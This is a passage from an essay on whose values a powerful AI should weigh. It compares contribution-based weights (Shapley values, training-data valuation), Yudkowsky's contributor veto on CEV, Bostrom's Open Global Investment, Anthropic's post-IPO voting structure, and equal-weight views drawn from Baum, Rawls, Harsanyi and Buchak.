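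Justice Everywhere's *Is the Market Wage the Just Wage?* objects that this view applies to textbook models of markets in equilibrium, not to real markets. Herzog, in *Just Wages in Which Markets?*, argues that real wages also reflect various forms of power, so we shouldn't dismiss people's sense that some are unjust. That seems right. If power helps to set wages, high pay is also weaker evidence of a large contribution. Heath's own position leaves little intact besides the incentive argument.

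Behrle accepts, for the sake of argument, that markets pay people the value of what they add, and that talent can be a basis for desert. He objects that adding up individual contributions misses what people achieve only together. In *You Didn't Earn That*, he imagines a hundred workers who build a house that multiplies any wheat placed inside by a hundred. The house would still have been built if any one of them had been missing. Ninety-nine of the workers can each grow one bushel, and the last can grow ten. If we reward each worker for the difference they make, the last one gets 1,000 bushels and the others get 100 each. These rewards use up all 10,900 bushels and give nobody any credit for the house.

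The Shapley value partly meets this objection. Suppose the house needs at least 51 builders. In half of the possible orders, the most productive worker joins before there are enough people to finish it and so adds only ten bushels. That worker's average falls from 1,000 bushels to about 555, while the others' rises from 100 to about 105. If the house needed 99 builders, the averages would be about 127 and 109. But calculating these averages requires knowing what every smaller workforce would have produced, which nobody ever observes.

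The same problem arises for the people whose writing trained a language model. Suppose, crudely, that a model is worth 100 units once a company has a tenth of the available text, and that more text adds nothing. Removing one writer's work then changes nothing, so each writer's marginal contribution is zero. The Shapley value gives the writers 10 units between them and the company 90. If the writers formed a union that could withhold all the text, each side would get 50. Because text is abundant, the writers' contribution looks small unless they organize, even though the text is the same in both cases.

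Measuring contributions in money adds another distortion, which Behrle mentions and sets aside. Work is worth more on the market if it benefits people who can pay more. Weights based on market contribution would therefore favour those who had served the rich, and would bias the AI towards people who were already powerful.

### Who contributed?

Besides engineers and money, an AI project needs chips, electricity, sites for its data centres and a great deal of human writing. Each supplier has suppliers of its own. Behrle compares a product manager at Apple with the miners who dig up lithium for its batteries: without lithium there would be no devices to manage, but any one miner makes very little difference. A claim based on contribution could pass from an AI company to its chip makers, and from them to the people who mine and refine their materials.

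Host states provide law, security, land and electricity. Behrle is wary of basing a claim on law and security, because almost everything people do depends on them and they support all workers alike. That is a good reason not to let a government claim most of what its own citizens produce. It is a weaker reason when comparing countries, since a state that hosts the data centres has provided something that most others haven't.

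Matt Bruenig (2013), in *Leftist desert theory*, points out that production also relies on contributions from people who are now dead, such as the invention of calculus. He argues that if people are entitled only to what they contribute, as much as 90% of what an economy produces is owed to nobody in particular and should go to everyone.

We can test this on the running example by adding Earlier Science, a party that everyone needs in order to build anything. The Shapley value splits each gain equally among those who are necessary for it. Builder's 40 solo units now need both Builder and Earlier Science, who get 20 each. Blocker's 10 solo units now need both Blocker and Earlier Science, who get 5 each. The other 50 units need all three, who get 16.7 each. Earlier Science ends up with 41.7 units, Builder with 36.7 and Blocker with 21.7.

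If all 100 million people inherit the share of Earlier Science equally, Bystanders get 37.5 units, up from zero, only because we stopped crediting living people with the work of dead ones. If we count nine essential discoveries as nine separate parties, the past gets about 86 units, close to Bruenig's figure. The past's share therefore depends on how we divide up the history of science, and facts about calculus don't determine how to do that.

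Builder would refuse either division because it can secure 40 units alone. In the first case, it would get about 37, even with its people's part of the inheritance. Dead scientists can't withhold discoveries such as calculus, so their contribution gives their heirs no bargaining power. Dividing by contribution can therefore conflict with keeping powerful parties in the project, and anyone who appeals to both contribution and bargaining power has to decide which takes priority.

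Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might reward some of the dead directly, for example by carrying out their wishes for the future or helping their descendants. If contribution is the basis for weight, it is hard to explain why a contributor's weight should lapse at death. If it lapses only because the dead can't respond to incentives or make trouble, then contribution was not the basis for the weight.

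### How far contributions can be measured

Researchers have put the most effort into measuring the contribution of training data. Calculating exact Shapley values for n sources requires the worth of all 2^n groups of sources, over a billion for thirty sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* instead estimates these values by sampling 64 random orders and retraining a small stand-in model. But training sets contain billions of items, and *Content ARCs* (2025) calls scaling such methods to that size an open problem.

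*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, divides newer shortcuts for valuing data into faster approximations and methods that require no training, including one that prompts a language model to estimate an example's value. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values the preference data that developers use to align models. People who supply such data already have some influence over a model's values, whether or not anyone has given them a weight.

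Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, show that with many contributors the calculation becomes much simpler. One dataset's value is then close to

(n_i / n̄) × c_i × H / I,

where n_i is the dataset's size, n̄ is the average size, I is the number of contributors and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1). The term c_i measures how far the dataset differs from everyone else's in ways that affect performance. Going from a thousand contributors to a million cuts the value about 520-fold. A writer whose work resembles everybody else's has a c_i near zero, however long it took to write. The model assumes that performance depends on the mix of data and not on the total amount, so it probably undervalues ordinary text that helps mainly by adding bulk.

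Tests on real systems are less encouraging. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared fast estimates of musicians' contributions with a direct test, which removes one musician's catalogue from the training data and measures the effect. The comparison covered 22 catalogues of audio recordings and 100 catalogues of melodies and harmonies. Two methods could rank the musicians similarly and still give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. For 6 of the 22 audio catalogues, one method's scores moved in the opposite direction to the true contribution.

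Zhang and colleagues found that flat fees were better for nearly all the musicians, because scores this noisy would make royalties risky. A flat fee limits the damage from a bad estimate. An error in how a powerful AI weights people's values could be much harder to correct. Even a perfect version of the direct test would still face Behrle's objection that removing one catalogue at a time misses what similar catalogues contribute together.

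Comparing different kinds of contributor is harder still. In *AME*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) try to divide the value of an AI-generated image among the training images, the base model, the fine-tuning and the user's prompt. They score each combination of these contributions by how closely its images resemble the final one. When a combination lacks the base model, they substitute a standard one, so the base model's developer gets credit only for improving on what is already available.

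Shi and colleagues also reduce the credit for earlier stages, by about 10% for work one stage before the output, and penalize contributors who achieve little alone. They chose these settings to match people's judgments of who had contributed. That is a sensible way to build a payment system that users will accept, but it can't show whether those judgments are right. Defending unequal weights with a formula fitted to people's opinions about who deserves more would be circular.

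### What contributors are paid

Even a perfect measure of contribution might have little effect on what contributors receive. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a profit-maximizing platform pays each musician a flat fee equal to what the musician could earn without licensing, however much the catalogue adds. Those outside earnings shrink as other musicians sign up and AI music competes with human recordings, so contributing to the system weakens every musician's position in the next negotiation.

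*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) similarly predicts that AI companies will find royalties attractive if courts require creators' consent, because royalties would spare them from negotiating licences in advance. The image library Shutterstock already pays contributors 20% of its AI licensing revenue and lets them opt out, according to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025).

Contributors can also lose leverage by being paid. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside content from an AI trained on both. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales up, or she would leave and take her data with her. Once it must share its AI revenue, her share is enough to keep her on the platform without those sales. The platform then raises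 the price of human-made work, and she loses all her customers but ends up with more money. An AI developer could similarly pay its contributors in a way that leaves them richer but gives them less say.

In the model, rewarding creators for their contribution is also different from giving them an incentive to stay. Equal shares of the AI revenue keep the weaker creator on the platform even when her data adds little. If the platform pays by contribution instead, her share may not cover her costs, and she may leave. A project that wants to keep all its contributors may therefore have to pay some of them more than their measured contribution warrants.

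## Proposals that give builders and investors a larger say

Contributors can be paid without getting any say in what an AI values. Two proposals would also give them a say. Yudkowsky would let the contributors to a CEV project accept or reject its result, but not edit it. Nick Bostrom would leave companies to build AGI and let people all over the world buy shares in them, which would usually carry votes.

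### The contributors' check on CEV

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes his check to guard against cases like the following. Suppose Fred funds a CEV project, Grace works on it and Evelyn decides not to oppose it. The AI gives everyone's extrapolated volition equal weight and finds that 90% of people, however much they learned and reflected, would happily own artificial people as slaves and hurt them. Fred, Grace and Evelyn are among the 10% who would be appalled. A minority with strong feelings can often protect itself under CEV, but here the majority would enjoy its power so much that the minority's objection would be outweighed.

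In that case, Yudkowsky argues, the usual reasons for sharing control no longer hold. Fairness to the majority has to be weighed against fairness to the artificial people. The sponsors wouldn't be betraying their supporters, because by assumption the majority neither supported nor permitted the project. The sponsors also can't defer to the extrapolation as wiser than they are, since they judge its answer to be monstrous.

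His solution has the AI go through these steps:

1. Extrapolate everyone with equal weight, without acting on the result.
2. Extrapolate the contributors alone, weighted by contribution, and ask whether they would let that result through. If so, carry it out.
3. If not, extrapolate everyone again, but discard the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors accept this fallback version, carry it out.
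4. If they reject that too, shut down safely and leave people to decide what to do next.

In the first extrapolation, the AI also removes any worry about the check, so that nobody weakens their wishes in order to pass it. It ignores the contributors' strategic preferences too.

Yudkowsky suggests three possible measures of contribution, perhaps in some mixture: what a person actually did, what one could reasonably have expected them to accomplish, and how much they did out of what they could have done. These can differ widely. If Fred gives $10 million out of a fortune of $1 billion and Grace gives $50,000 out of her $100,000, Fred counts 200 times as much as Grace by amount, but Grace counts 50 times as much as Fred by the fraction given. None of the measures clearly applies to Evelyn, who only stood aside. If standing aside counts as contributing, the check rewards the power to block as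 well as work.

### How modest is a yes-or-no vote?

Yudkowsky's check is a much weaker bargaining tool than an ordinary veto. If an equal division per person left Builder and Blocker with 10 units between them, an ordinary veto would let them hold out for the 50 units they can secure separately, or even the 100 they can secure together. The check wouldn't let them do this, because a small share isn't a horror.

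Yudkowsky defends the check with the principle "Our own power may not be used against us". He argues that fairness doesn't oblige the contributors to run an AI they would regret having built. This is a good argument for letting them stop, because nobody has a duty to finish a machine that will do something monstrous, no matter how many people want it.

The fallback version needs a further argument, because the AI would impose a future on people after discarding some of their wishes. Yudkowsky's answer is that people who think it is fine to act unilaterally can't complain when someone acts unilaterally against them. That works against people who would disregard everybody, but less well against the slave-owning majority that the design was meant to deal with. They might treat every human considerately and not count artificial people as others. The filter would catch them only if its designers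 had already decided that artificial people count, which the majority disputes.

The check also depends on the contributors having better values than the majority, which contributing money or code doesn't guarantee. The filter for people who would abuse power doesn't apply to the contributors' own vote. If 90% of them wanted slaves too, they would let the first result through. By the Shapley values of 65 and 35, Builder's 1 million people would hold 65% of the influence over the check. Each of them would count about 17 times as much as a person in Blocker, and Bystanders would have no influence.

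Yudkowsky sees the danger of letting a project's members override its results. He imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV system and are horrified that its output includes no glorious deaths in combat. Extrapolating the contributors should help, since better-informed Greeks might have seen the appeal of peace. But the check is meant for cases where extrapolation fails to remove a majority's cruelty, so extrapolation could also fail to remove the contributors' prejudices. The investor who wants the galaxies filled with one kind of civilisation might sincerely find every other future horrible, and the AI would remove only that investor's strategic objections.

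After a shutdown, the contributors still have the technology. The AI can ignore strategic thinking in their extrapolated selves, but the actual people who decide what to build next can still act strategically. Suppose they would approve one possible design in five. If they can keep redesigning the system, any system that eventually runs will come from that fifth, so their veto lets them steer the outcome. Yudkowsky warns against taking a dozen tries at CEV for a different reason, which is that the version that finally passes may just be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

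Restricting what the contributors learn can limit steering. In another version of the check, a single volunteer looks at the result and answers "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". The project's members would know that something was wrong but not what. That would make it hard for them to adjust the result to their taste, but also much harder to fix a real mistake.

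### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model that relies on company law and property rights instead of extrapolated wishes. One or more companies develop AGI, and investors from any country can buy shares. Bostrom works through a version with a single American company, "AGI Corp". Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would also own a significant part.

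The host government would regulate the company and could stop it from selling a dangerous product or developing a more advanced model. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise more believable, the company could place data centres in several countries. It could also give foreign governments cryptographic keys that would let, say, two thirds of them together halt its data centres. The keys would deliberately give blocking power to countries that might otherwise have none.

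Bostrom describes the status quo as an imperfect version of this model. He doesn't claim strong conviction in it and intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence. His case is largely comparative. Unlike a nationalized American "Manhattan Project", open investment needs no huge public budget. It is also easier for existing companies and their backers to accept, and it divides power between the company and the government, so neither could act entirely alone.

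Bostrom also argues that open investment would be less unequal than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and a national project in which all Americans have equal stakes at 0.96. For comparison, giving Builder 65 units, Blocker 35 and Bystanders nothing has a Gini coefficient of about 0.955. Open investment is therefore slightly more equal than a very unequal alternative, though taxes on the profits would spread the benefits further. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

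An international AGI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be more inclusive, but Bostrom thinks it would be slow to set up and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. His model is closer to Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which countries' votes reflected their investment and use.

He also doubts that treaties protect partners as well as property law does. Britain worked on the first atomic bomb under written agreements that promised continued cooperation, but the United States ended that cooperation in 1946. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, whereas the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, even from foreigners.

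*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) reports the criticism that even the United States may be unable to make credible promises to investors. Bostrom replied that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country. Compensation is also limited because it replaces the value of a share but not the vote that came with it. Bostrom's own example of the Sioux shows the difference. They have refused the $100 million that the US Supreme Court awarded them in 1980 for the illegal taking of the Black Hills, because they want the land.

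The model could also reduce conflict, since a rival state that owns part of a project has less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom admits that shares wouldn't currently be enough to make America's rivals give up their own AI efforts, though they might slow those efforts a little. A country with 20% of the shares would receive 20% of the dividends, but it could still lose every vote. If its main fear is that another country will use the AI to dominate it, dividends won't be much reassurance.

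### From owning shares to setting values

Shareholders influence an AI's values only indirectly. They elect directors, who appoint the executives who decide how to train the model. Since a majority can win every vote, a shareholder with 30% may have no effect on the outcome. A 30% weight in the AI's goals would at least count on every question, including those the majority hardly cared about.

Companies can also separate votes from profits. Bostrom describes three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of the company's shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread, but suggests that founders and other key parties could receive top-class shares.

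Many people own shares through funds that vote on their behalf. Bostrom cites an estimate that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. He compares this to citizens delegating power to politicians, though few people choose a pension fund for its views on what an AI should value.

Very rapid AI progress would weaken shareholders' control further. Bostrom expects that regulation would then fall behind and the outcome would depend more on the values and competence of the particular people in charge. Annual shareholders' meetings would also be too infrequent to keep up, so investors might have the least influence when the company was making its most important decisions.

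### The windfall objection

Bostrom's paper also appeared on LessWrong, where Wei Dai objected that the model would legitimize giving founders and early investors extra influence over the universe, or at least enormous profits. Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction. He thinks the people who built and funded such companies have made the world worse by increasing that risk. If he is right, their contribution is negative, and an argument from desert would count against giving them a larger say.

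Bostrom replied that rewards elsewhere in the economy have little to do with anyone's effect on extinction risk. He thinks there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people earned by investing time or money under the existing rules. Praise and blame may be a better response to what they did. Governments could still tax the winners, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. The model excludes taxes approaching 100%, which would be confiscation.

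This is a reasonable defence of letting people keep money they expected to earn, but a weaker defence of their influence. A founder could pay the extra tax by selling ordinary shares and keep the ones with 1,000 votes. People who invested under the existing rules could expect dividends and a vote for directors, but nobody promised them a say in how the rest of the world would live. Bostrom argues that the realistic alternatives are worse, so he doesn't need to claim that investors deserve such a say, which he had doubted in *Superintelligence*.

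Another commenter would accept the model if regulators made sure that most of the investment went into safety research, and if they diluted or redistributed existing owners' shares so that a few early backers didn't hold most of the votes. The second condition does address influence, but it would also make the model much less attractive to the people who currently control AI companies, and their consent is one of the main arguments for the model.

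Wei Dai also recalled that, under the offer he declined, small investors would have put their money into a separate vehicle whose manager would have held all their voting rights.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that Anthropic was the first company developing the most advanced AI models to list on a stock market, and that buyers from New York, London and Tokyo wanted shares. The final size of the public offering was 1.127 billion shares, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The offering is therefore a good test of whether opening an AI company to investors spreads influence as well as profits.

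Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. The "general vote" below covers most matters put to shareholders, including the election of some directors.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
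| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

The founders' 50.1% comes from a single Class F share, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to use it. If they can't form a majority, the share generally follows the Class A vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing new shares doesn't dilute the 50.1%, and that the founders can keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. The arrangement ends once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

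The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares after the offering, which carry 1.6% of the general vote. If all seven founders agree, they control about 61% of the vote. On the same figures, the shares in the public offering, which cost about $94 billion, carry roughly 7.5%. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

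*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, own 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock, all without a general vote. Google and six other technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares, which carry a claim on profits but no general vote, alongside the public offering. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares.

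Even the founders can't choose most of the board, because the general vote elects only three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. Anthropic intends the trustees to be financially disinterested, and they choose their own successors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it appoints. So the people with the most formal power in the company didn't get it by investing or by working on the technology. The trustees are supposed to help the company serve humanity's long-term benefit, though the public has no vote in choosing them.

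The company justifies giving the founders so many votes by pointing to their judgment, rather than claiming they have earned them. Its filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. The founders are hardly neutral judges of that claim, but there is a serious argument behind it. Investors might press the company to put profit ahead of safety, and founders with a majority can refuse. Spreading votes as widely as Bostrom would like would weaken that protection.

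The details of Anthropic's structure are unusual, but concentrated votes are common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. SpaceX, which listed in 2026, concentrated power in Elon Musk. At Anthropic, the protection against outside shareholders will partly outlast the founders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone, so shareholders will need several years to replace all the directors they elect. Bostrom's model relies on familiar corporate law, which lets founders sell most of a company while keeping control of it.

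However, formal voting power doesn't always decide the outcome. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the formal power to dismiss him and no duty to increase shareholders' profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and employees who held equity pressured the company until Altman returned five days later. Two of the three remaining directors who had dismissed him then resigned.

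Anthropic's business partners could have similar leverage. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, such as remedies if Anthropic fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights isn't evidence that anyone has used them to apply pressure. Still, a supplier that Anthropic couldn't easily replace might have more influence, even without a vote, than a Class A shareholder who can vote.

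## Equal weight for every person

The contributors' check and open investment would both leave Bystanders with little or no say. Impartial weighting ignores power and contribution. It usually counts each person once, but people who accept that can still disagree about how to divide the 100 units.

### Three kinds of equality

If everyone has an equal vote, Bystanders make up 90% of the electorate and could vote themselves all 100 units. Dividing the units equally per person would instead give 1 unit to every million people, the same 1–9–90 division as before.

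Giving everyone's utility equal weight does not always favor the same division of the units, because the result depends on what people want. If everyone values the units in proportion to the amount, every division ties. If everyone has the same tastes and values each extra unit less than the last, an equal division scores highest.

But when tastes differ, equal weight can produce unequal shares. Suppose half an equal share fully satisfies each Bystander, while everyone in the other two groups wants ten equal shares. Each person's utility rises steadily from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best. A unit then adds 20 times as much to the sum if it goes to Bystanders, so the AI first satisfies them with 45 units and leaves 55 for the others. People in Builder and Blocker end up with 11 times as much per head, on average, as Bystanders.

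| Rule | Builder | Blocker | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, with simple majority rule | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal resources | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Equal weight, same tastes, diminishing returns | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Equal weight, easily satisfied Bystanders | 55 shared with Blocker | 55 shared with Builder | 45 |
| Individual fallbacks first, the rest per person | 40.5 | 14.5 | 45 |

The fourth row depends on the 0-to-1 scale. John Rawls objected that treating everyone's best outcomes as equal, and their worst outcomes as equal, requires arbitrary moral assumptions. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied that he compares people by imagining life in their circumstances and with their tastes, not by using such a scale. To judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, for example, we should ask how much they like fish.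 Harsanyi thinks such comparisons make sense because the same psychological laws govern everyone, but he admits that the comparisons are often wrong. The 0-to-1 scale is easier to apply, but it treats a mild wish and a desperate need alike if each is at the top of somebody's scale.

The last row matches the Nash solution when every person has a veto. Here Bystanders have no veto, and Builder and Blocker could leave together with all 100 units. The last row gives them 55 in total, so they have to accept a norm of fairness that stops them from leaving. Even then, a member of Builder gets 81 times as much as a Bystander, because the rule gives people equal weight only in dividing the surplus.

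### What designers must decide before counting

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone designing an AI to follow society's values must first decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, since its answer would depend on how they had set it up. Democracies have the same problem when they decide who can vote on voting rights. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

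Who has standing can change the result as much as any weight. If Builder creates 100 million digital people who count equally, it has 101 million of the 200 million people, so an equal division gives it 50.5 units, Blocker 4.5 and Bystanders 45. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes three options for a democracy in this position: deny some people an equal vote, restrict the creation of new people, or let voting power go to whoever can afford the most copies. One way to deny equal votes is to make new people share their creator's vote. This would restore the 1–9–90 division, but each member of Builder's enlarged population would count for about a hundredth as much as a Bystander.

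Baum also worries about future generations. If they have no standing, an AI could use up resources to benefit people alive now. But future people could outnumber us so heavily that, if they had equal weight, everyone alive now would have almost no influence.

Baum illustrates the problem of measurement with an environmentalist who drives fast. An autonomous car that learned from her driving would speed, whereas one that gave her a questionnaire would save energy. Studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, using different methods and kinds of outcome, have found annual rates from −6% to infinity. A rate of −6% means the future matters more than the present, while an infinite rate means it doesn't matter at all. So two AIs that measured people's values differently could give everyone equal weight and still reach opposite conclusions about the future.

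CEV's extrapolation is another method of measurement, and Baum doubts that it always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks Benatar's values were probably better before that reflection.

Aggregation can go wrong even with three voters and equal votes. If their rankings are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Taking account of how strongly people feel can break this cycle, but only if the AI can compare those feelings. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade off against anything else. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict driving, an AI might record two infinitely strong preferences pointing in opposite directions. It could cap them, but that would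 misrepresent both people.

People may also try to change who gets counted. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that an AI designed to follow the values of everyone currently alive could give someone an incentive to kill their opponents. Fixing the list of people in advance would reduce that incentive, but someone would still have to choose the date on which to fix it.

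### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi describes a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official. Most people wouldn't call that a moral judgement, and the same is true of Builder's preference for 65 units. To make a moral judgement, the capitalist has to choose as if he had an equal chance of taking anyone's place. If he also maximizes expected utility, he will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. For a fixed population, this is the same as maximizing an equally weighted sum of utilities.

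Rawls also has people choose behind a "veil of ignorance", but without using probabilities. They don't know their wealth, talents or moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts this with John Locke's social contract, in which people know their circumstances when they agree. Women, and men without much property, might then give up their equal political rights to get the benefits of political society. The veil prevents this bargain because people can't use advantages they don't know they have.

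Rawls argues that people behind the veil would first secure equal basic liberties. They would then allow economic inequalities only if these made the worst-off as well off as possible. Rawls calls this the difference principle, and Harsanyi treats it as an application of "maximin", the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) explains that the philosopher Lara Buchak takes a middle position, in which everyone's interests count but those of worse-off people count for more. Her method starts with what the worst-off get and adds the gains of those above them, discounted for risk. One of her examples squares the probability of each gain, so a 10% chance of doing better counts as 1%.

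To compare the three views, suppose unequal rewards would speed up the project and increase the total, but leave Bystanders with slightly less than an equal share of the original 100 units. For simplicity, assume each person's utility equals the amount they get, measured in units per million people.

| Bystanders | Everyone else | Average (Harsanyi) | Worst-off (Rawls) | Squared probabilities (Buchak) |
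|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.71 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2.81 | 0.9 | 1.09 |

Harsanyi's rule ranks both unequal divisions above equality, and the difference principle ranks both below it. Buchak's example ranks only the division with the larger gains above equality. None of the three requires equal resources regardless of the consequences. Even the difference principle would allow higher rewards for Builder if they also raised Bystanders above 1 unit per million.

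It is unclear whether Rawls's principles would allow Builder extra weight in the AI's goals. The weight must be equal if it is like a political liberty, but it can be unequal if it is more like the powers of an office and the inequality helps the worst-off. A weight in the goals of an AI that governs everyone seems closer to a political liberty, but Rawls was writing about constitutions and economies.

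Harsanyi's main objection to maximin is that it can make a decision depend entirely on a very unlikely disaster. Someone in New York with a dull job would have to turn down an excellent one in Chicago because the plane might crash. The difference principle, which applies maximin to society, would require giving the only dose of an antibiotic to a terminal cancer patient, who would gain a few months, instead of to an otherwise healthy patient whom it would cure.

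These are strong objections to giving the worst-off absolute priority. But Harsanyi's argument assumes the equality it is supposed to support. He notes that his assumption of equal chances can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. Someone who thinks contributors should count for more could imagine a 65% chance of landing in Builder instead of 1%. People who already accept equal weight can use the veil to work out what that principle implies, but they can't use it to refute someone who rejects the principle.

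Weithman objects to the equal-chance assumption for a different reason. In Buchak's version, people behind the veil need to know how many people would end up in each social class under every principle they consider, and Weithman thinks it implausible that they could. This would be even harder to know for a society with superintelligence, which might also have to decide how many people there will be. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that decision theory can't settle the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi because it comes from different moral ideals. Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view.

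According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls uses a hypothetical agreement to work out what our existing convictions require, not to create new obligations. The encyclopedia offers this as a reply to the common complaint that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. The reply is a reasonable defence of the method, but it won't persuade a Builder that doesn't share those convictions.

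Bostrom and colleagues point out that the veil of ignorance is partly real, since nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, where or when. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. They therefore have a selfish reason to agree in advance to share the gains, as insurance.

The leader in the race has less reason to want this insurance. Suppose two parties compete for all 100 units, and each party's utility is the square root of what it gets. A leader with an 80% chance of winning values the gamble as much as 64 units for certain, and the other party values its chance as much as 4. Both would prefer an 80–20 split to the gamble, but the leader would refuse an equal split, which it would accept only if its chance of winning were below about 71%. Equality is therefore easiest to agree on early, before anyone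 has a large lead.

### Compensation for imposed risk, and continuity

Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* that a project would owe everyone compensation for the risk it imposed. Bostrom and colleagues apply this to a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They generalize it into a principle of compensating people in advance for risks others impose on them, since payment after a disaster is useless if the victims are dead.

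Under this argument, Bystanders have a claim even if they contribute nothing and have no power to object. The size of the claim depends on the risk. If the project has a 5% chance of killing everyone, an equal share exactly compensates a person for whom death would be 19 times as bad as the share would be good. If the chance is 1%, the same share compensates someone for whom death would be 99 times as bad. Bystanders would therefore have a claim to much less than 90 units if the project were safe enough, and if it were very dangerous, there might be no share large enough to compensate them.

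Money might be enough here too, without any weight in the AI's goals. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful work.

The same paper gives a reason to preserve some of the existing distribution of wealth and power. Superintelligence could concentrate both in fewer hands. For instance, it could replace human labour so that most income goes to owners of capital, and automated surveillance could let a regime survive with little public support. Superintelligence could instead reshuffle people's positions, making their current wealth a poor predictor of their future wealth. Anyone who dislikes these changes, on principle or because they expect to lose from them, has reason to want continuity.

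This counts against both extremes in the running example. Giving Builder and Blocker everything would concentrate the benefits in 10% of the population. Equal resources would avoid that but would break any link between a person's present and future position. A commenter on Arbital's CEV page asked what someone made dictator of the world tomorrow should do if they didn't want to be a jerk. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it was, and people would have good reason to object to either.

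Continuity is a weak defence of existing inequality, though. Bostrom and colleagues present it as a reason for people who already dislike such changes, and don't argue that the present distribution is fair. Continuity is also a better argument for gradual change than for permanent privilege. The girl in Azerbaijan may benefit from stable institutions, but she has little reason to want her family's present share of the world's wealth fixed for ever.

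### Abundance makes generosity cheap

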